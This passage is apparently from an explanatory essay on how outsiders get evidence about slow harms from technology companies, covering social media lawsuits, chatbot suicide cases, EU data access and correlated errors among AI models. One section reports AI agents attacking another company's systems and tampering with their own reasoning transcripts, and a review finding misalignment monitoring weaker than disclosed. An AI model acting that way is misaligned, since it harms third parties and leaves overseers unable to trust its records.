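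The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needed the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee is also holding back a draft on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. Under that draft, a party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce some evidence that it is, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. Only fifteen judges in a survey by the courts' research centre reported dealing with the issue.

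Rule 707 would seldom decide a case about a slow harm, because the plaintiff needs experts anyway. The committee's notes are still a useful guide to questioning an expert who relied on AI. Suppose an epidemiologist used a language model to find cases of an illness in a million doctors' notes. Under the committee's notes, a judge would ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the result could be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side had access to the system. An opponent could use these questions to find out whether the model made more errors with exposed patients than with unexposed ones.

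Some honest experts will have trouble answering questions about the AI they used. A lawsuit over a slow harm can last ten years, and AI companies often withdraw a model after two or three. An expert who used a commercial model in 2026 may be unable to run it again at a trial in 2033, though one who used a downloadable model and kept a copy could. Access is harder still when the defendant owns the system, as a technology company might, because the plaintiff must first obtain the evidence from the company through discovery.

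## Who can get at the evidence when a technology company holds it?

Clair Patterson could measure lead in Greenland ice without the Ethyl Corporation's permission. No outsider can independently find out what Instagram showed a 12-year-old last year, because its owner, Meta, keeps that record on its own servers. Researchers can ask people how much they use a platform, but people remember it badly. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's own estimates with automatic logs and found a correlation of only 0.38 (*A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*).

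Errors of that size can hide a harm. Suppose time on a platform has a true correlation of 0.20 with symptoms of depression. If people's errors in estimating their time are unrelated to their mood, a survey that relies on those estimates will show a correlation of about 0.20 × 0.38, or 0.08. Detecting this weaker correlation takes roughly seven times as many people (1/0.38²). The company has accurate logs, but it usually doesn't know which of its users became ill, so a good study needs both the company's logs and records of users' health.

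### Two verdicts in March 2026

The lawsuits over social media and children are the closest test so far of whether outsiders can get records held by technology companies. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, generally protects companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers challenged the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters.

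The jury saw internal documents that the lawyers had obtained through discovery. "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens," one read. Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. The documents were strong evidence of what executives wanted and knew, but they could not show what the apps had done to Kaley.

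The companies argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They also pointed to medical records of abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. The jurors only had to find that Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, not that the apps were the only cause. They deliberated for days and, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), voted 10–2 against the companies. Because the verdict concerned one woman, it provides little evidence of how many other teenagers the apps have harmed.

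A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Investigators from the state's justice department had posed as children online to show that sexual predators could reach minors there. This method doesn't require the company's cooperation, and anyone with the legal authority can repeat it. But a decoy account shows only what a child might encounter, so the investigators could not learn from it how many real children had been harmed.

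New Mexico also had an easier legal task than Kaley, because it sued under a consumer protection law and did not have to trace one person's illness to an app. Penalties under such a law can be very large. In a second New Mexico case, about privacy, a jury counted nearly 43.9 million violations, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the judge relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, many of which Facebook continued to repeat after its employees had warned that it could not keep its promises.

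Meta's lawyer objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered from them. That objection might have defeated a suit over an injury. Here the state could win largely on the company's words and records, although Meta is expected to appeal. But a law against deception protects people only from companies that make false or misleading statements, so the state would have a much weaker case against a company that promised nothing about safety.

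### Appeals, settlements and a new auditor

The Los Angeles verdict may be overturned. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. Throughout the trial, their lawyers had questioned whether the evidence about design was really about users' posts, which Section 230 covers. If a higher court rules that it was, thousands of similar suits will be at risk.

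Since March, companies have mostly settled. All four defendants settled the first test case brought by a school district less than a month before trial, according to Gizmodo. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, followed in November. Another school-district trial is in preparation. A settlement can be the best outcome for an injured person, but it means no jury weighs the evidence and no witness has to explain the documents in public.

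In August the judge in New Mexico's child safety case added $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million, and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features, improve its age checks and limit how its chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal. The total is less than six days of the company's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

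The largest settlement came on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in California. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and settled separately with Texas for about $1 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing. Teenagers will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent decides otherwise. Roughly $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

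In that trial, George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram, testified that only 0.165 per cent of teenagers, about one in 600, had switched on an optional reminder to take a break. He said that when he raised this, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against lawsuits. Meta could truthfully tell parents that the reminder existed without revealing that almost nobody used it, which only someone with the internal figure would know. Under the settlement, the reminders will be on by default.

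An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents will check whether the company complies. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any "material weakness", but other recommendations are not binding. Summaries will be public, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. Minnesota's tobacco settlement, by contrast, left the companies' documents open to anyone.

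The auditor also can't see privileged material, which broadly means confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. This protection is normal, but a company can abuse it by copying a lawyer into awkward discussions. The federal judge approved the deal after raising concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Before the trial, she had called the number of Meta's requests to keep evidence sealed "shocking".

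### Why a company might stop measuring

Lawyers can obtain a damaging study through discovery only if the company carried it out, so a company that never measures a harm can honestly say it has no evidence of it. In their complaint against Meta, quoted in Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, the states refer to an internal report on four million Instagram users under 13. They also accuse Meta's researchers of taking care not to uncover such users in their studies. Meta sharply cut its internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked its findings on teenagers in 2021.

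This is a serious loss, because a company can run experiments that outsiders can't. It can give a new feature to a random half of its users and use the rest as the missing comparison group. Instagram did something similar in 2020 with "Project Daisy", hiding the number of likes on posts after research had associated getting few likes with worse mental health in some teenagers. Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. The states alleged that Meta had estimated that hiding likes would reduce its advertising revenue by 1 per cent, and had then decided against hiding them by default.

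In November 2025, Reuters used court filings to report on another experiment, a 2020 project called Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said it did so because the method was flawed. The method did have a real problem, because people who know they have given up Facebook, and have read that it is bad for them, may report feeling better for that reason alone. But that is a stronger reason to run a better experiment than to stop.

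Outsiders have run one such experiment themselves. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave the site for four weeks. That group's well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, a small but detectable effect. Outside researchers with funding can therefore learn something without the company's help, but they can't pay a random group of children to start using Instagram at 11 and see how they are at 20, or switch off one feature and keep the others.

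### Chatbots leave a transcript

Much of the best evidence about a chatbot is on the user's own phone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His father found months of his conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August. They stated in their complaint that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam had, and that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The family could present this evidence at the start of the case, whereas Kaley's lawyers needed years of litigation to learn what Meta had known.

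OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. It gave the court the full conversations under seal, arguing that the excerpts in the complaint lacked context. Both accounts of the transcript can be accurate, because a program that urges someone to seek help 100 times can still do harm in the rest of the conversation. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, but what he would have done without it can only be inferred.

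Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Megan Garcia had already sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI then barred under-18s from open-ended chats, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. At that point no jury had decided a case over a chatbot and a suicide, so causation was still untested.

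Transcripts also don't help families who can't open the account. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which she may never have used herself. Her son had also died, and according to the complaint, OpenAI had refused to hand over the full chat history.

A transcript covers only one person, so the public depends on OpenAI for the total. In October 2025 the company published an estimate that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made them suicidal, since many people in despair presumably turn to it because it is free and available at night. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company gave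 no figures for earlier months. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing.

Courts can order a company to disclose far more than one person's conversations if the plaintiff has a suitable legal claim. The *New York Times* and other publishers have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to give their lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds and lost again in January 2026. A random sample of that size would be very valuable to an epidemiologist. But the publishers got the conversations to look for copied articles and must keep them confidential, and researchers studying mental health have no comparable legal claim.

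Regulators can sometimes demand evidence without a lawsuit. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children. It can make such demands without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The US Surgeon General lacked a power like this in the 1920s, when the makers of leaded petrol could reply that they had no data. But the commission decides how much of the answers to publish, and it relies on the companies having measured those effects.

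### The European right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access without a lawsuit. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these companies' non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to minors and to mental health.

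A national regulator checks the application and sends the request to the company. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it says it doesn't have the data or thinks access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides. The data can include records of what a platform recommended and results from tests of new features. If researchers could link such a test to health records, one study would have an accurate measure of exposure, a randomly assigned comparison group and a medical outcome. No plaintiff in the American cases had a study with all three.

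Companies have resisted even the simpler part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Unlike a litigant in American discovery, a researcher using Article 40 can request data but has no general right to read executives' emails. The law is therefore more useful for measuring a harm than for proving that the company knew about it.

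The law doesn't fit chatbots well. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties apply to a service only after the Commission designates it. Conversations are also more private than posts. Researchers could study a feed's effects from lists of what the platform showed people, but studying a chatbot's effects may require reading what people confided to it.

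### When the company pays for the research

Companies can also invite outside researchers to work with them, and they have published some unflattering results this way. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The trial randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but it had no group without a chatbot, so the finding about heavy use can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonely or lonely people used it more. Such a group would have been inexpensive to add, and it would have addressed the more important question of whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

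Medicine offers the best evidence that funding affects results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies pay for trials of products they have reason to expect will work. No equally thorough comparison exists for AI, but researchers in both fields depend on a company that knows more about its product than they do and would prefer favourable results.

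A company can influence a study without changing its data. Meta paid for experiments around the 2020 American election with outside academics, who took no money from it and had the final say over their papers. One experiment found that showing people posts in chronological order instead of the usual feed did not measurably change their political attitudes. Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project had appointed to observe it, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff knew what data existed and the academics had to rely on what the staff told them. Bagchi and colleagues later showed that Meta had been using emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the feed used for comparison was not its normal one. Meta had announced many of these measures at the time, but readers could still easily draw the wrong conclusion about the feed's effects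 in ordinary years.

Research on jobs has led to a similar dispute. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them had complained that the team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its research. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading the published papers, because those don't show whether OpenAI held others back.

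The amounts are also small. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million in total for independent research on AI and mental health. By comparison, the PFOA survey covered only one stretch of the Ohio valley, and its $400 payments to participants alone came to about $28 million.

Meta's settlement with the states includes a new research foundation, which will get data from users who consent. Consent protects privacy, but it can distort the results. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 teenagers have a serious problem with Instagram, and that 5 per cent of them agree to share their data, while 10 per cent of the other 90,000 do. The foundation would receive data from 500 teenagers with a problem and 9,000 without one, and would estimate that 5.3 per cent have a problem rather than 10 per cent. Researchers could correct for this if Meta gave them basic totals for the users who refused. IAPP, a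 privacy professionals' association, quotes Meta as saying that the data will "advance independent research into teen well-being", but how independent the research is will depend heavily on who chooses the questions.

### Letting a reviewer inside

An outside reviewer can read material that a company won't publish. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and not because of its safeguards or training. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

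Someone who had read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. This is a single case, and it concerns sudden catastrophes rather than slow harms, but it is direct evidence that what a company withholds can change an expert's judgement. To Anthropic's credit, METR could see the examples and publish its criticism. A company that expected a hostile review could decline to have one. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

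Even complete records may be hard to use. In 2026 METR spent six days investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Platformer reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some found ways to tamper with the transcripts of their own reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the main authors, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI to analyse the incident.

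| Way in | Who can use it | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone with a viable legal claim | Emails, internal studies, user records | Sealing and settlements keep much of it from the public |
| State investigation | Attorneys general and regulators | Decoy accounts, records they can demand | Depends on political will and a suitable law |
| Article 40 | Approved researchers | Platform data, including tests of features | Covers only designated services and risks in the EU |
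| Voluntary disclosure | Whomever the company chooses | Whatever the company chooses | Outsiders can't see what is missing |
| Outside audit | A reviewer whom a company or court admits | Systems, staff and unpublished material | The public usually gets a summary |

The routes are more useful in combination. If a regulator learns through legal discovery that a company ran an experiment, it can tell researchers what to request, and an auditor can check whether a published percentage matches the logs. At present, confidentiality terms often prevent this cooperation. The auditor of Meta's settlement could come to know more about teenagers and Instagram than any other outsider and still be unable to share any data with scientists.

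### Harms with no plaintiff and no law

All these routes fail for some harms because nobody is in a position to complain. If years of relying on a chatbot made people slightly worse at writing or judging an argument, each would probably blame age or tiredness. Nobody would sue, so there would be no discovery. Consumer protection law would also be a poor fit unless the company had claimed that its product improved those skills.

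Other harms fall on people who never used the product. If an employer's AI system rejects a job application, the applicant has no transcript and may not know that the system exists. Harm may also come from several companies' products at once. A student who uses one chatbot for essays, another for companionship and a third inside a search engine leaves part of the record with each company, and a court could not easily hold any one of them responsible for the combined effect.

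The remedies so far are narrow too. The settlement with the states protects only people under 18, so adults with the same problem get no time limits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, points out that the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed largely unchanged, so teenagers will spend less time with much the same recommendations. The settlement also gives individuals no right to sue if Meta breaks it, although they can still bring their own claims over injuries.

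Time may be the biggest obstacle for slow harms. Pathologists can find asbestos fibres in a lung decades after the exposure. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. This protects privacy but would leave little to study if an effect took 20 years to appear. A law could require the largest companies to deposit the records of a small random sample of consenting users with an independent archive. One in 2,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be 400,000 people. If half were heavy users and half were light users, researchers could detect a rise in an illness from 1 to 1.1 per cent, provided someone also recorded who became ill.

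## What happens if all the watchdogs use the same few AI systems?

Watchdogs that obtain separate evidence may still read it with the same AI system. If a scientist, a reporter, a lawyer and a regulator all ask the same model which studies matter, and it leaves out an important one, all four may overlook it. Having several watchdogs is safer because one may catch what another misses, but only if their errors are largely independent. Language models from rival companies make many of the same errors, though how many depends heavily on the task.

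### Why shared failure matters more than individual skill

Suppose four watchdogs each miss 30 per cent of harms. If their misses are independent, all four miss only 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose they all rely on a tool that blinds them to the same 10 per cent of harms, while each still misses 30 per cent overall. Each must then miss about 22 per cent of the remaining harms, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222 = 0.30. The proportion that all four miss is

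*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*⁴,

where *s* is the shared failure and *q* is the rate at which each watchdog misses the remaining harms. This comes to 10.2 per cent, more than twelve times the earlier figure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same formula for groups of AI models.

| Watchdogs | Each one misses | Shared failure | All of them miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 30% | None | 0.8% |
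| Four | 30% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Four | 15% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Eight | 30% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Four | 30% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Four, one of them without the tool | 30% | 10%, for the other three | 3.3% |

Halving every watchdog's miss rate or doubling the number of watchdogs barely reduces the share of harms that escape them all. Halving the rate of shared failure nearly halves that share. Having one watchdog work without the tool reduces it even more, although that watchdog is no better than the others. Even if it missed half of all harms, only 5.5 per cent would escape all four.

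The usual statistics can hide this problem. In the second row of the table, the correlation between any two watchdogs' misses is only 0.26, which looks harmless. In the third row it is 0.63, because the watchdogs have removed most of their separate errors and kept the shared ones. So the correlation can rise even when every watchdog improves and the number of harms they all miss stays almost the same. Chen proves that with three or more models, how often they all fail together cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs, so someone has to test them all on the same cases and count the shared failures.

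These figures are invented, and they assume that a watchdog always misses whatever the tool misses.

### The same wrong answer

If two models give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation, whereas different wrong answers would alert a watchdog that something needs checking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time.

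Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Still, the more accurate the models were, the more they agreed on their errors, even when different companies had made them. Different company names also don't guarantee that two products differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

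Shared errors are also common among newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two AI answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since three accurate models would all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer was wrong.

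Agreement among many models can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues also used ten judges, made by prompting each of five small models in two ways. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. With the same correction as for pupils at the same school, the ten were worth only about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

Chen measured the real equivalent of the 10 per cent in the example, the proportion of questions that every model gets wrong. The test covered 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent of 330 mathematics problems. The best single model failed on 16.4 per cent, so about a third of the problems it got wrong were ones that no other model solved.

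When models could choose from a list of answers, at least one of them got each of 79 science questions right, but when they had to write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of the questions (12.7 per cent). A watchdog's questions seldom come with a list of possible answers. With only 10 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent, and newer models can presumably solve some of those questions. Exam questions also can't show how often models would all overlook a harmful chemical.

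*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher figure in forecasting, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure is misleading because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so their errors can be highly correlated without a shared flaw.

### Do people catch the tool's mistakes?

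Sharing an AI system makes watchdogs miss the same harms only if they follow its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with the system.

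The dangerous cases were those where the physician was right and the system was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the system's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in a citation. Still, the result suggests that people who treat a list of sources as proof risk accepting wrong answers.

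If four watchdogs had each reached the right answer and then saw an equally persuasive citation for a wrong one, all four would give up the right answer about 18 per cent of the time (0.65⁴) if they decided separately. Human judgement could therefore prevent much of the shared failure. But the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the system's, whereas someone who consults the AI first may never form a view that conflicts with it.

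*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to admit ignorance, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. The effect could be serious for slow harms, because "nobody has studied this" is the honest answer about thousands of chemicals.

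People don't always follow AI advice, however. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected about 39 per cent of its wrong advice, but also 28 per cent of its right advice. Richer explanations changed how often they followed the advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Spiro found no sign that experienced forecasters on the website Metaculus had taken on the models' errors after ChatGPT's release. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated.

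### The same omission

An omission gives readers no claim to check, and language models are bad at noticing omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), they often failed to identify deleted text even when they had the original to compare with.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. A second model then read the consultation transcript and scored both the flawed note and an intact version. Depending on the instructions, these checkers scored 79 to 94 per cent at telling the two apart when a fact had been added or altered. For omissions they scored only 50 to 63 per cent, and random guessing would score 50. In an earlier study with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a hospital that replaces a human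 reader with an AI checker may lose this ability without noticing.

Rival models also tend to leave out the same things. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 real papers, with authors' names and citation counts hidden, and let them cite at most ten from each set. All eleven models left out the same 19 per cent of the papers. If each had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 1 per cent ((2/3)¹¹). The models favoured papers about core methods over applied ones, and even the best mixture of models kept about 55 per cent of the overlap beyond chance. Four watchdogs who each asked a different company's model for the ten key studies could therefore all miss the same applied study, such as one about a particular factory.

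All the papers were about one machine learning technique, so models may behave differently with toxicology papers. Eight experts who did the same task showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them did most of the work. Their choices were also hard to distinguish from random ones, which makes them a poor standard for the models. Some of the models' shared preferences may have reflected good judgement.

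The preference disappeared when there was no limit on citations, because the models then cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers. Asking for every relevant study is therefore safer than asking for the ten most important, but somebody then has to read them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a test of AI tools on a collection of 102 articles. The only tool that cited all 18 of the most substantial articles also cited nearly all the others.

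### The same topic never raised

Nobody can count harms that no one has thought of, so the evidence on neglected topics is indirect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 per cent. Work that uses AI moves towards the areas with the most data. This is the wrong direction for slow harms, because a chemical that nobody has measured has no data to attract researchers.

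*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that, in most fields it covers, the five most popular topics account for about 20 percentage points more of the papers that use AI methods than of other papers. This may be partly because AI methods suit some topics better than others. If so, the difference doesn't necessarily mean that other topics have lost researchers.

Language models in particular have not clearly narrowed science so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found almost no change in the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics after 2022. Diversity appeared to fall in the health and life sciences, but much of the fall came from stock phrases, and it shrank when the researchers removed 105 of them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who used language models cited more books and more recent, less-cited work. An assistant that searches widely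 could draw attention to a neglected warning.

Researchers also disagree about whether different models produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models, asked 50 times each for a metaphor about time, mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and many others, and different instructions made the answers more varied. Metaculus forecasts and metaphors are both very different from toxicology. Still, if models suggest causes of disease the way they suggest metaphors, four watchdogs who ask what could be making a town ill will mostly get the same first suggestion, and would have to ask for less obvious ones.

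### How much of this is new?

Watchdogs shared sources long before AI. Many newspapers print the same agency reports, and lawyers search the same few legal databases. The industry-funded research on leaded petrol came close to causing a total shared failure, and Grandjean's count of chemicals shows how narrow scientists' attention was even without language models. It is therefore fair to compare shared AI systems with these older shared sources, not with four perfectly independent watchdogs.

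Some of the models' shared errors may come from people. Spiro found that the models' errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as human forecasters' errors had before ChatGPT, although the comparison covered only five subject areas. The range of work one system can do is new. The same model can now sort a reporter's documents, review a scientist's paper and, unlike a news agency, summarise medical evidence for a judge.

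Watchdogs also use AI for only some steps. The Associated Press searched leaked documents with AI but also interviewed sources, and the blood samples in West Virginia would have contained PFOA whatever mistakes a model made. But a model that helps choose whom to interview or which chemical to test for can affect all the later work, including what people do themselves.

Another reply is that anyone can compare models from different companies, which helps on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while several other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. In the citation test, however, Claude and Gemini models had similar preferences. Two models can therefore check each other well on one task and poorly on another, so a court pilot that uses several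 firms' models would have to test them on court documents.

### Keeping errors separate

A watchdog can choose models by testing them on proven harms. For drugs, the dated list of side effects that Kefala and colleagues compiled would be a good start. The most useful result is the number of harms that every model misses. If four models are tested on 300 known harms and at least one model catches each, the true rate at which all four miss harms of that kind is probably below 1 per cent (3 divided by 300). The rate may be higher for undiscovered harms, since they could have gone unnoticed because they are harder to see.

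The best model to pair with a leading one may be a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

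A watchdog looking for overlooked harms can have a person investigate whenever any model flags a concern, instead of taking a vote among the models. This takes time because there are more false alarms to check. If five models each raised false alarms in 5 per cent of cases and their errors were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 23 per cent of cases.

Primary records are a better check than another model, because two models may have learned from the same mistaken summary. Someone who checks an AI summary of inspection reports should first list the violations in the reports, then look for each one in the summary. Fox and colleagues improved their AI checkers with this method. One version caught 25 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of intact notes, while another caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent. Both versions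 missed most of the notes with omissions, so a person should check the most important facts.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Libraries and universities would maintain them. The collections would make a model's claims easier to check, but if everyone relied on the same one, everyone would share its curators' omissions. The paper also proposes that AI systems keep a record of the evidence and tools behind each conclusion. If watchdogs recorded which model they used at each step, they could find and redo the affected work when someone discovered a blind spot in a model.

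Institutions can use AI and still do some work without it. A regulator could have staff read a random 5 per cent of side-effect reports unassisted, and reporters can classify documents before they see the model's answers, as the *New York Times* team did. Both methods use some of the time AI saves, but they keep people in practice. They can also reveal an omission that all the models share, which comparing the models with each other wouldn't show.

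## Is the loss of human influence to AI a harm these institutions could correct?

A regulator can keep some of its staff working without AI only if someone with power over its budget wants that. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the people who want it may lose that power as AI takes over more of the work. AI would then be a slow harm that also weakens the institutions that correct such harms. If the hypothesis is wrong, AI is a powerful technology with serious side effects, and these institutions can deal with them as they did with lead and asbestos, though they should act faster this time.

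### Why institutions serve people

In *Position*, the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep economies, states and cultures working more or less in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other exists because these systems can't run without people. A company has to pay its workers, and their wages let them influence what other companies produce. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold money or refuse orders. Ideas spread through people, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends not to last.

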